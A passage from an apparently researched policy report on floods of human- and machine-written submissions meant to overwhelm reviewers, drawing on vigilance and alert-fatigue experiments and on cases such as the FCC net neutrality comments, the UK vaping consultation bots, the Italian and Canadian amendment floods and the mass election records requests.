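The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more cancers there. The researchers could not run a better-controlled comparison, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients suddenly had cancer.

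The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before they report one, and give up searching sooner. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms during normal work (20% against 27%), which fits this account, although the difference could be chance. Mathias Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that many laboratory misses are slips of the hand by people who have fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". Participants caught many of these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. If such slips are the main cause, a committee that can reopen a file is at less risk of lasting misses.

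One in ten of the example board's 300 genuine applications has a serious flaw. If an attacker adds 200 sound decoys, the share falls to 6%. Judging by Wolfe's figures, the board would probably miss only slightly more of the flawed applications because flaws had become rarer. Pushing the share down to 1% would take 2,700 decoys, which would cost only £324 at 12p each, but the board would run out of reading time long before its members' expectations became the main problem.

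These percentages can't be assumed to hold for documents. A target in a picture is either there or not, and the searcher decides in seconds, whereas a reviewer may take half an hour to follow an argument and can use a checklist. The experiments make it plausible that reviewers become less watchful when flaws are rare, but they don't measure the size of that effect for text.

### Alerts that are mostly false

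Security analysts' work is somewhat closer to a board's, because they have to read each alert and decide whether it deserves further work. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, noted that experts often blamed false alarms for poor performance without having tested the claim. They recruited 52 volunteers from a university's computing courses and security office to act as junior analysts. Every alert concerned an account that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. The volunteers used a playbook of travel times and warning signs to decide whether to pass each alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

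The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to see either 25 real threats and 25 false alarms or seven real threats and 43 false alarms. The second mix, in which 86% of alerts were false, is closer to what analysts face at work. The researchers excluded one person who had failed an attention check, leaving 51 for the comparison.

The group with more false alarms needed about 40% more time, a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. Both groups handled the same number of alerts, but this group took longer on each one, 21 seconds instead of 16. A flood of doubtful items could therefore slow the reading of genuine ones too, an effect the simple models leave out. The volunteers may have seen too few real threats to learn what one looked like.

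The evidence on missed threats is weaker. The group with more false alarms caught an average of 69% of real threats, compared with 78% in the other group, but its median was higher (86% against 83%), and the difference was not statistically significant. With only seven threats per person in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Layman and Roden contrast their result with an experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, whose participants got worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

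The volunteers' referrals were much less reliable in the group with fewer real threats. The median volunteer in that group was right about 33% of the alerts they passed on, compared with 80% in the other group. This is mostly because that group saw many more false alarms and few real threats. Both groups judged about three quarters of all their alerts correctly. A senior colleague receiving the less reliable referrals would still spend most of the day on ones that led nowhere.

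No new alerts arrived while a volunteer was working on another, so the experiment did not test the interruptions in Huang and Zhu's model. The slower group reported no more effort or frustration than the other, which does not support the idea that a bad mix of items exhausts people quickly. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, while real analysts work such shifts for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, defines fatigue partly as a fall in accuracy over a shift, but the evidence it cites for that fall is analysts' accounts of their own work.

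Hospital studies offer larger numbers but are less tightly designed. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations, and they override many of the warnings. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81% of doctors felt overwhelmed by the volume of alerts and 55% admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The hospital then switched off two types of minor alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, probably because doctors had already been ignoring them. The result suggests that a body can cut some of its incoming material with little harm, but it does not show whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

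*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* summarises a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. Busy wards may differ from quiet ones in other ways, and the nurses rated their own vigilance, so the comparison cannot establish that the alerts caused these differences.

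### Whether readers can tell

Reviewers could save time if they recognised machine text at a glance. In October 2019 Max Weiss tested this on a real consultation about Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. As he recounts in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, he trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on older public comments. His program then submitted 1,001 new comments in four days, 55% of the 1,810 the site received. The site blocked one of the internet addresses he used, but his program carried on from the others, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019).

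Weiss also paid 108 people on an online work platform to sort comments into human and machine-written. Even after practising on easier examples, they were right only 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, although the model that wrote the machine comments was tiny by later standards. The participants were not agency staff, who would know the subject better and might notice odd claims.

Weiss's experiment came as close as any of these to flooding a working body, but it did not test exhaustion. He stopped once his comments were in the majority, told the agency and withdrew them. He did not measure how long officials spent on them or whether they read anything else less carefully. An experiment that measured these effects would have to waste public officials' time and put other people's submissions at risk, which is presumably why nobody seems to have run one.

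Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner measured how often officials answered machine-written letters, though they sent each official far fewer. In 2020 they had students write letters to state legislators, arguing a left-wing or right-wing position on six issues such as gun control and taxes. GPT-3, a successor to Weiss's model, produced more letters like these. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between the students' and the machine's, as they explain in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Brookings). Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of the machine's, according to Cornell University's account of the study, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023).

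The difference was statistically significant but small. It disappeared for gun control and health, and on education the machine-written emails did slightly better. If half the emails were machine-written, legislators and their staff wrote about 2,500 replies to those emails, whose senders did not exist. This supports the premise that worthless items consume time, even where nobody is legally required to answer.

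A reply is an imperfect sign that the reader was fooled, since an office may send a standard answer to any civil email, and an office that doesn't reply may still have read the message. Some legislators spotted fakes. One noticed a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father, and others with small districts said they could tell from an unfamiliar name. Such clues would help a parish council more than a national ministry. The experiment sent fewer than five emails per legislator, so it could not show what an office does when it receives five thousand.

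Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that untrained readers are bad at recognizing machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written people's descriptions of themselves and were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Expertise in the subject does not reliably help. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that eight spine surgeons could not tell which applicants had used AI for their personal statements, and that 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. At that rate, a lecturer who rejected everything that looked machine-written would discard more than a third of the human work.

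Practice with language models may help more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also notes that people who use a language model for their own writing every day identified machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. A body might therefore do better to ask its heaviest AI users to screen suspicious material than to train everyone. These readers could still struggle to judge text that an attacker had edited to remove the usual signs.

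One recent experiment appears to link detection with fatigue. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news fragments were written by a human or a machine, and whether they were genuine or fake. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". Reviewers who tired like this would reject honest submissions, unlike patent examiners, who approve too much.

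This finding deserves little weight. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which leaves only about 46 judgments of human text if people judged both kinds in proportion to their numbers. Half the participants saw 12 fragments or fewer, so the decline after 30 comes from an unusually persistent minority. The published totals also conflict. The paper states that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318.

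Readers may find machine text easier to spot in a batch than in a single item. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions and measured how similar the comments were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.54 for ordinary agents and 0.23 for the people in the original discussions. Giving each agent a different personality lowered the agents' average only to 0.46. Software that compares meaning might therefore group machine comments even when each is worded differently, although real supporters of a campaign also tend to make the same few points.

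Doubt about who wrote a submission may slow reviewers down even if they never settle it. Naito expects this because knowing the source helps reviewers decide whether they are reading a measurement, a professional opinion or a guess, but he acknowledges that nobody has measured the delay. Experiments have shown that people rate the same text as less accurate when it carries an AI label, whether or not the label is correct. Widespread suspicion could therefore harm honest writers, as the pooling argument implies.

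### Whether people leave

Driving people away is the form of the tactic that experiments have tested least. The closest experiments, on online discussion, do not show that meeting machine text is enough to make people withdraw. Chakraborty and colleagues placed 221 students in nine discussion threads for four days, some with only human participants and others that also included AI agents. In the human-only threads, 63% of participants never got a reply, compared with 21% to 27% in the threads with agents, where the students' own comments also covered a wider range of ideas.

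These agents answered people whom everyone else had ignored, whereas an attacker's text would push genuine contributions out of sight. Earlier research that the paper cites found that people often stay silent in online communities because they feel unwelcome or get too few responses. A flood of machine text could drive people out by leaving them unanswered, whether or not they minded the text itself. The student experiment did not test this. Its results are also less certain than one would expect from the number of students, because it had only nine conversations to compare and what one student wrote affected what the others wrote next.

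*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which people in an online discussion were given AI tools that suggested replies, started conversations or commented on drafts. The researchers warn that AI help can bring in more people and more text, but risks lowering the quality of what people write afterwards in the same thread. The participants used the tools themselves, so this resembles incidental overload more than an attack. If the warning is right, a committee that has to read such discussions would find them longer and less useful.

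Political participation may respond differently, because people write to officials to influence them. If they believe that machine letters have made officials suspicious of all letters, they may stop writing. The Social Science Research Council lists a 2025 project by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Bryce Dietrich on whether knowing that AI might write letters to officials changes how people think about taking part, but the listing gives no results.

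None of these studies tested whether overload makes reviewers resign. The security volunteers worked for an hour in exchange for course credit or a raffle ticket, and they had no job to leave. The patent study tracked examiners for up to a decade, but it compared their work before and after promotion and did not test whether having less time per application made them quit. The doctors reported feeling overwhelmed, but many people complain about a job for years without leaving it. A volunteer can leave an ethics board far more easily than a doctor can leave medicine, so even a good study of doctors might underestimate the risk of resignations from such boards. For now, the evidence on people leaving under such loads comes from case histories and from interviews with software maintainers.

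## Mass submissions to rule-makers, legislatures and public debates

Experiments can show how a tired reader behaves, but only real cases, in which the sender had something to win, can show whether anyone sets out to tire readers. Two useful tests are whether the sender stood to gain from delay and whether the material took anyone long to read. Most of the best-known mass submissions fail at least one of these tests and look like attempts to outnumber the other side. The clearest examples of deliberate exhaustion come from parliaments, where the senders were members.

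### Net neutrality, 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, moved to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record 22 million comments. New York's attorney general investigated them and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Tali Arbel's Associated Press story *New York Attorney General* (2021).

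Three sources account for almost all the fake comments. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the industry's main trade associations, paid for more than 8.5 million in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California sent 7.7 million against it. Another 1.6 million opposing repeal came from someone the investigators never identified.

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment. Richard Pierce, an administrative lawyer, puts the total at $8.2 million, which would be 96 cents per comment. His statement is attached to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Both per-comment figures are far above the 12p that a Computer Weekly columnist estimated for a machine-written tax appeal.

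Most of that money was meant to pay for recruiting people. Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect contact details for marketers, to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they made up the responses and attached the names of real consumers without their consent. One company copied its names from a stolen database. The student used automated software and fake names, presumably for very little money. A language model would make such comments cheaper to write and more varied, but a campaign that wants its supporters to look real would still need believable names and addresses.

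The industry's aim is unusually well documented. According to internal papers, it wanted to show "widespread grassroots support" for the repeal and to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for it. Exhausting the commission would have worked against that aim, because the old rules stayed in force until the commission finished. The student's 7.7 million comments fit the tactic better, since opponents of repeal stood to gain from delay, but there is no sign that he was trying to hold up the decision. He also used millions of different names, which would have been pointless unless he expected someone to count them.

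The flood of comments did get in the way of the commission's work. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, wrote in another statement attached to the ACUS recommendation that it often overwhelmed the electronic filing system, and that searching for comments that might contain useful data became "well-nigh impossible". He gives no figure for staff time. At two minutes each, 22 million comments would have taken one full-time employee about 350 years to read, but most were form letters that nobody needed to read individually.

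The fakes came to light because people found their names on comments they had never written. By November 2017 the attorney general's office had been investigating for six months. The FCC had not answered its repeated requests for records, so the office set up a website where people could search for their names and report misuse, as Pullen (2017) reported in Fortune. A 2021 essay on Schneier on Security argued that the fakes were detected because the operation was crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that looked genuine.

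The FCC went ahead with the repeal in December 2017. The fake comments probably made little difference, since Pai already favoured repeal and the fakes were split almost evenly, with 8.5 million for and 9.3 million against. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The broadband companies paid nothing, because the investigators found no evidence that they directly knew of the fraud. A sponsor that avoids asking its contractors how they find supporters may therefore run less risk than the contractors.

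### The British vaping consultation, 2023

In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on creating a "smokefree generation" and reducing vaping among children, partly by restricting disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses and flagged 90,835 (76%) as the work of bots. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath analysed the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They used the department's published reports and a freedom of information request, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

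Every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers. All but two answered exactly three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported them.

The department identified the bot responses by their technical traces. The online form took people through its questions along a set path, and the flagged responses contained data that did not fit it. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The department has not disclosed its exact methods, and it withheld the metadata under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, so Maani and Gilmore could not check whether it had classified the responses correctly.

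The evidence does not establish that AI produced the flood, though much of the press coverage said it did. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) is one example, and the Guardian called the flood a coordinated attempt to use AI. Maani and Gilmore wrote of bots and automated responses without saying what technology produced them, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also refers only to bots. A short script can tick three boxes 90,000 times, and people could write such scripts decades before language models existed.

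The empty text boxes are the best clue to the sender's aim, and they suggest an attempt to change the totals rather than to cause delay. The responses changed the totals but gave officials almost nothing to read. Written answers take up most of the reading time in a consultation of this kind, because software can add up ticked boxes. A vape seller might well have gained from a few months' delay, but anyone trying to cause one would have done better to fill in the written answers. Maani and Gilmore could not identify the source, its intent or any commercial sponsor, but thought the scale and uniformity of the responses suggested a coordinated campaign. They also noted that the tobacco industry had previously organised mass submissions to consultations.

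In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Campaign responses can come from real people, so this case resembles an organised letter-writing drive more than a bot attack, but the department still had to handle over five times as many submissions as it did in 2023.

The government excluded the flagged responses, and its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* response reported a total of "nearly 28,000". The ban on disposable vapes went ahead, and the wider Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Historic Smokefree Generation Law Will Protect 4 million Young People* (2026) from ASH, an anti-smoking charity. A department spokesperson told the Guardian that its controls had "worked effectively in this case", which seems right for the responses they caught.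 But a program that followed the form's normal path, wrote plausible answers and sent them slowly from many addresses would have left none of the traces the department described, so some of the remaining 27,921 responses could also be fake.

### The Southern California air board, 2025

The more than 20,000 emails that CiviClick's platform sent to Southern California's air pollution authority did contain text for someone to read. Delay would also have suited opponents of the gas appliance proposal, since it would have kept the existing rules in place, as the board's narrow rejection did. This campaign is therefore the most plausible case of exhaustion among the three.

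Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, including in a sponsored article for the trade website Campaigns and Elections. The article described the agency's staff as "reeling" from the campaign, according to Slashdot's *Southern California Air Board Rejects Pollution Rules After AI-Generated Flood of Comments* (2026). This presents the strain on staff as a selling point. But the article was advertising, written after the vote, and "reeling" may mean only that the scale of the opposition surprised the staff, so it is weak evidence of what Klink intended beforehand. Still, the article suggests that future clients could come to see the burden on staff as part of what they are paying for.

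It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake. Of the five people who answered the agency's check, three denied sending one. Even if those five were a random sample of the supposed senders, that result would be consistent with a true share of fakes anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, because people who have just learned that a stranger used their name have more reason to answer than people who remember sending the email.

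Sources also differ on how much AI was involved. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, and Government Technology reported that the platform had generated the comments. Planning Magazine said only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" them. An AI-powered platform might write each letter or only help a campaign choose whom to contact, and CiviClick's description of itself doesn't show which happened here.

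Environmental groups have asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) lists what remains unknown, including who paid for it and whose identities it used without consent. The article adds that CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina, where local officials have reported denials from constituents. Agency spokesperson Rainbow Yeung called the number of comments "unusually high", according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. There is no public record of how many hours staff spent on the comments.

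### The federal grants rule, 2026

A high comment count on a government website can be misleading. On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants that would let political appointees decide what research the government funds. When the comment period closed on 13 July, the government's comment site, Regulations.gov, reported 496,769 comments, but visitors could read only a little over 50,000, according to Lindsay McKenzie of the American Institute of Physics.

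News outlets and advocacy groups repeated the larger figure. The American Council on Education's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026) cited "nearly 500,000 comments" as evidence of overwhelming opposition. But presentofcoding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* examined the posted comments and concluded that the true total was probably close to the number already public. It argued that a flaw in how the site counts comments makes the total easy to inflate, and that patterns in the data support the lower total.

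Such a gap can also have innocent causes. An agency may take weeks to post what it has received, and ACUS suggests that agencies can post one representative example of identical comments as long as the total they report includes the copies. A tenfold difference is therefore not proof of manipulation. Still, if the analysts are right, about nine tenths of the counted comments did not exist, and an estimate of an agency's workload based on the site's counter could be about ten times too high. At two minutes per comment, one employee would take about eight years to read 496,769 comments, but about ten months to read 50,000.

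The American Physical Society and the American Geophysical Union openly organised part of the response, asking their members to comment and giving them online platforms to help them write, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*. These platforms may have been technically similar to CiviClick's. The important difference is whether the people named as senders knew about and agreed with the comments, and nobody has accused the scientific societies of inventing supporters. The societies wanted OMB to read the objections and withdraw the rule, so any burden on its staff was incidental overload. Nobody has shown who inflated the counter, if anyone did. An inflated counter would have taken up no reading time, but it could have misled people about the strength of the opposition.

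### Amendments by the million

The clearest evidence that people use volume to obstruct comes from parliaments. In September 2015 the Italian Senate was considering Prime Minister Matteo Renzi's constitutional reform, which would have replaced the Senate with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League and one of the Senate's vice-presidents, submitted 82,730,460 amendments. The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015) reported that his software had produced them by repeatedly changing a letter or a punctuation mark in the same sentences.

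Calderoli said openly that he wanted to stop the bill. He announced that "every means are permitted, including this one" in defence of democracy, and boasted that he had probably broken every record. He only needed the Senate to have to process his 82 million amendments, whether or not anyone found them persuasive, and he did not pretend that 82 million people agreed with him.

The rules required officials to print each amendment on a separate sheet, which an Italian news agency estimated would use 412 tonnes of paper. Calderoli later withdrew about 10 million. Spending one minute on each of the roughly 75 million that remained would have taken senators more than 140 years without a break.

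The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, ruled them all inadmissible six days after Calderoli filed them, without judging their content. He said he could not examine such a number without creating a precedent for blocking parliament "indefinitely", according to Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015). The ruling left about 383,500 amendments, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato, Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega* reported. Those would still have taken almost nine months at a minute each, day and night. The reform later passed both chambers, but voters rejected it in a referendum in December 2016.

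Calderoli's 75 million amendments failed partly because there were so many. Nobody could seriously argue that the Senate had a duty to consider that many changes to commas and letters, and it was obvious how the software had generated them. Ten thousand amendments that each raised a slightly different point would have been much harder to dismiss without appearing to silence the opposition.

In late 2023, a committee of Canada's House of Commons faced a flood of amendments closer to that size. The government's Bill C-50 was meant to help workers as the country moved to cleaner energy, but the Conservative opposition argued that it would cost thousands of energy workers their jobs. The Conservatives proposed 19,600 amendments to the 18-page bill, more than a thousand per page, according to CTV News' *Liberals accuse Conservatives of using AI for amendments to jobs bill*. They also filibustered,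 and one meeting became so noisy that two members could not hear the motion and voted the wrong way.

Some members suspected the use of AI. One asked in the House how it was "humanly possible" to write so many amendments so quickly (openparliament.ca, 2023). In a later exchange, another demanded a yes or no on whether the Conservatives had used AI (openparliament.ca). The number alone does not show that they did, since Calderoli had produced more than four thousand times as many amendments eight years earlier with a program that swapped characters.

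The government used its support in the House to limit the time available. According to a machine-made summary of the debate on openparliament.ca (2023), the government said that Conservative obstruction was preventing the committee from hearing workers, and the Conservatives called the time limit undemocratic. The House adopted the order setting the limit on 4 December. The openparliament.ca transcript of the committee's meeting shows that when the deadline arrived, the chair interrupted debate on a Conservative member's proposal and moved the committee on to considering the bill clause by clause.

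The Conservatives proposed about 200 amendments when the bill returned to the full House. The Speaker used a standing power to select amendments and group them for debate, according to the journals of the House of Commons of Canada. The flood of amendments had taken up committee time and caused a public row, but the bill became law in June 2024.

The amendment floods by Calderoli and the Canadian Conservatives are better evidence for the tactic than any of the fake comment campaigns, because delay was central to their aims. These cases also qualify the cost models, which suggest an open intake channel as a condition for flooding. Only members can propose amendments in a parliament, but restricting who can submit offers little protection if nothing limits how much each person may submit.

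In both chambers, a presiding officer could also reject or group amendments, and a majority could change the timetable. A deadline, however, cuts short debate on serious amendments as well as frivolous ones. An opposition that expects the majority to use these powers may even welcome their use, because it can then complain that the government forced the bill through. Most oversight bodies lack such powers. A planning committee or an appeals office, for example, usually cannot vote to suspend its legal duties when submissions pile up.

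### Russian protest hashtags, 2011

In public debate, an attacker aims to use up the attention of the participants themselves. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, many people used Twitter hashtags to discuss the results and the protests against them. Automated accounts then filled those hashtags with junk. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara et al., 2014) cites a BBC report that the protests had been "swamped by spam".

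Computer scientists Kurt Thomas, Chris Grier and Vern Paxson studied the attack the following year. They found that about 26,000 fraudulent accounts had sent some 440,000 tweets. The unknown attacker had obtained the accounts from the market that supplies commercial spammers, and so could flood a political discussion without building a network of accounts.

This is closer to the "reverse censorship" that Wu described than to the campaigns to influence American rule-makers. The junk could work without persuading anyone or looking like public support, because people trying to follow the protests had to scroll past it. Thomas and his colleagues also found that Twitter's option to sort search results by relevance reduced the damage by filtering out much of the junk. Twitter had no duty to answer anyone and could push tweets out of sight without giving reasons. The flood did not silence the opposition,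 since large street protests went ahead that month, but nobody can say how many people gave up looking for news of the protests online.

### What American agencies must do with comments

How much work a mass comment campaign creates for an American agency depends on what the law requires the agency to do with the comments. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency proposing a rule must usually let interested people submit "data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant material and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have added a duty to respond to significant comments, which the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* in 2015. If the agency ignores a well-supported objection, a court can strike down the rule as arbitrary.

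The law does not make the number of comments decisive or require a separate reply to each one, so an agency can answer a million people who made the same point with a single paragraph in the final rule. Reeve Bull, then at ACUS, agreed in the Federal News Network interview *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* that a comment period is not a vote. His interviewer noted that an agency that receives the same information 50,000 times has in effect received it once. ACUS also endorses software that groups identical comments, which would make little sense if officials had to study every copy.

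An attacker can therefore impose far more legal work with different arguments than with repeated ones. Twenty-two million one-line comments add almost nothing to what the FCC has to answer, but 500 long submissions, each with its own technical objection, could take months. Wagner described this kind of excess when companies had to pay experts to write it, and language models now make it much cheaper. The duty to respond also gives an opponent of a rule a reason to hide one strong objection among thousands of weak ones. If staff miss it, the opponent can argue in court that the agency failed to respond. None of the cases here shows anyone doing this deliberately.

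Lawyers disagree about how much attention an agency should give people who only say they like or dislike a proposal. Pierce argues that such comments are worthless to the agency because the number of people who write in is not a reliable measure of public opinion. He blames the fake comment wars on the public's belief that numbers count, and predicts that companies with money at stake in other rules will copy them. He fears the resulting noise would make it harder for agencies and courts to find the comments that contain evidence.

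Nina Mendelson, another administrative lawyer, agrees that rule-making is not a plebiscite, but thinks Pierce's view leaves out too much. She writes that public affection for an animal is irrelevant to whether it is endangered, but that many other laws require agencies to weigh values as well as facts. Her example is a Coast Guard plan for zones on the Great Lakes where crews could practise with live ammunition. The agency thought the plan was justified and low in risk, but dropped it after strong public resistance that it had not anticipated. Mendelson wants agencies to acknowledge such views and answer them, even briefly, and to treat a large volume of comments as a reason to look into what is worrying people.

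Mendelson's proposal would not add much reading if officials could answer common views together, but it would make false identities more harmful. She is surely right that it should matter when a comment about disability access comes from a wheelchair user, but an agency that gives weight to a commenter's identity has a reason to verify it. ACUS's recommendation on managing mass comments leaves open the dispute over how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments. ACUS treats broad participation as good but acknowledges that poorly managed comments can contribute to delay.

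A large number of comments can also carry political weight that it lacks in law. When Gina McCarthy, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defended a 2015 water rule before a Senate committee, she pointed to the public comments. About 87% of them supported the administration's efforts, but about 90% had come from organised mass campaigns, according to E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*. The broadband industry wanted to give Pai the same kind of "cover". As long as officials can use large numbers this way, campaigners have a reason to produce them, and staff will have to process the comments even though the count is not binding.

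### How the EPA handled mass campaigns

*Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper by Steven Balla and colleagues, provides the best evidence on what agencies do with such campaigns. It examined more than 1,000 campaigns directed at the EPA between 2012 and 2016, each a set of identical or nearly identical comments that an organisation had encouraged its supporters to send. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, by Prasad, one of the researchers, summarises the results, which cover 21 proposed rules.

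Most campaigns were small, with a median of 408 submissions, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. Only two had more than 500,000. The average comment was 223 words. Environmental groups sponsored about 60% of the campaigns whose sponsors Prasad lists, and agriculture, energy and other industries sponsored a little under 30%.

The researchers compared 720 of the campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had submitted in their own names. In its published responses, the EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments. But it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average, and to each campaign three times. The final rules matched 42% of the changes that organisations had requested and 26% of those that campaigns had requested.

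The lower success rate does not prove that the EPA discounted campaigns for being mass campaigns. The campaigns mostly asked for stricter regulation, while companies often wanted more time or fewer requirements, which may be easier to grant late in the process. Organisations also sent more data and legal argument. Whatever the reason, sending more copies of a short letter seems to have been a poor way to change an EPA rule.

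The study is also somewhat reassuring about exhaustion. At the average size Prasad gives, the campaigns must have sent the EPA several million submissions, yet the agency acknowledged most of them and finished the rules. It could do so because the comments within each campaign were nearly identical. The study did not measure how many hours the work took or whether the campaigns delayed any rule, so it can't show that they were harmless.

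It also covers a period when campaigners had to choose between sending many comments and sending detailed ones. Only 11 of the campaigns had comments longer than 1,000 words, and the EPA referred to longer comments more often. With a language model, a campaign could send thousands of long comments that each make a different technical argument. The EPA would then have to give them the attention it used to reserve for submissions from companies and their lawyers, at least until its staff could work out which arguments were worth answering.

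## Campaigns that wore down small offices and single reviewers

The Environmental Protection Agency coped with mass campaigns partly because it could answer thousands of nearly identical letters together. Many public offices have far fewer people to sort what they receive. When a national campaign for voting records reached Polk County, Oregon, in 2022, county clerk Val Unger had a staff of two. They met several times with the county's lawyers and computer staff to work out what people wanted and whether the county could legally release it, according to InvestigateWest.

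### Records requests to election offices

The campaign grew out of the false claim that fraud had cost Donald Trump the 2020 presidential election. In mid-August 2022 Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow and a prominent promoter of that claim, held a meeting in Missouri. He told his followers to ask every election office in the country for its "cast vote records", the voting-machine files that list the choices on each ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump supporters have flooded local election offices with requests* (2022) reported that within weeks requests had reached offices in nearly two dozen states, many in identical words.

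Requests had been rising since 2020. In *FOIA-Flooded Elections*, the law professor Rebecca Green gathered figures from several offices. Election-related requests to Maricopa County, Arizona, rose from 100 in 2019 to nearly 1,200 in 2022, and requests to one North Carolina office rose from 16 in 2018 to 171 in 2022.

These counts are a poor guide to how much work the requests caused because, as the cost models would predict, the work each request takes matters more than the number of requests. Maricopa County received about 300 identical requests in one week of August 2022, according to KEYT's *Election officials confront waves of public records requests from Trump supporters*. The county could presumably answer them all with the same file. In Brunswick County, North Carolina, one person asked for the full paper record of a recount, and an employee needed days to copy it.

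Few offices have published how many hours they spent on records requests. Michigan's Bureau of Elections said in September 2022 that it had spent 600 hours on them that year, three times as many as in the past. That is about 17 hours a week, less than half of a full-time job, which a state bureau can probably absorb. The burden was heavier on local offices. One election worker in Florida reported that requests took up 60% to 70% of his time, and El Paso County in Colorado hired an extra person for its ten-person elections division.

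To protect the election, Clark and Washoe counties in Nevada suspended work on some requests until after the vote (Solis, 2022). Other offices felt they had to treat every copy as a separate case. One official told NACo, the national association of counties, that the county's commissioners wanted staff to give each request full attention even when the wording was identical. These accounts describe lost hours and delayed preparations, but no election that went wrong as a result.

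Many officials believed the requests were meant to create work. Matt Crain, who led Colorado's association of county clerks, called the campaign "a denial-of-service attack on local government". He pointed out that Lindell could have requested the records himself instead of telling thousands of people to. Gabe Rosenberg, a senior election official in Connecticut, thought the people sending the requests meant no harm but was less sure about whoever had written the template. He told Votebeat that the template's writers benefited partly because answering a request "takes up the entire day".

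These are suspicions, and the organisers' conduct partly contradicts them. Lindell denied that he wanted to disrupt anything. The timing looked hostile because clerks were about to send out postal ballots, but activists also had an innocent reason to hurry, since federal law requires offices to keep election records for only 22 months and that period ended in early September. An instruction sheet called "CVRs for Dummies" told activists not to ask for a county's records if other activists already had them. Hundreds of people ignored this advice, but an organiser who wanted to waste officials' time would be unlikely to give it.

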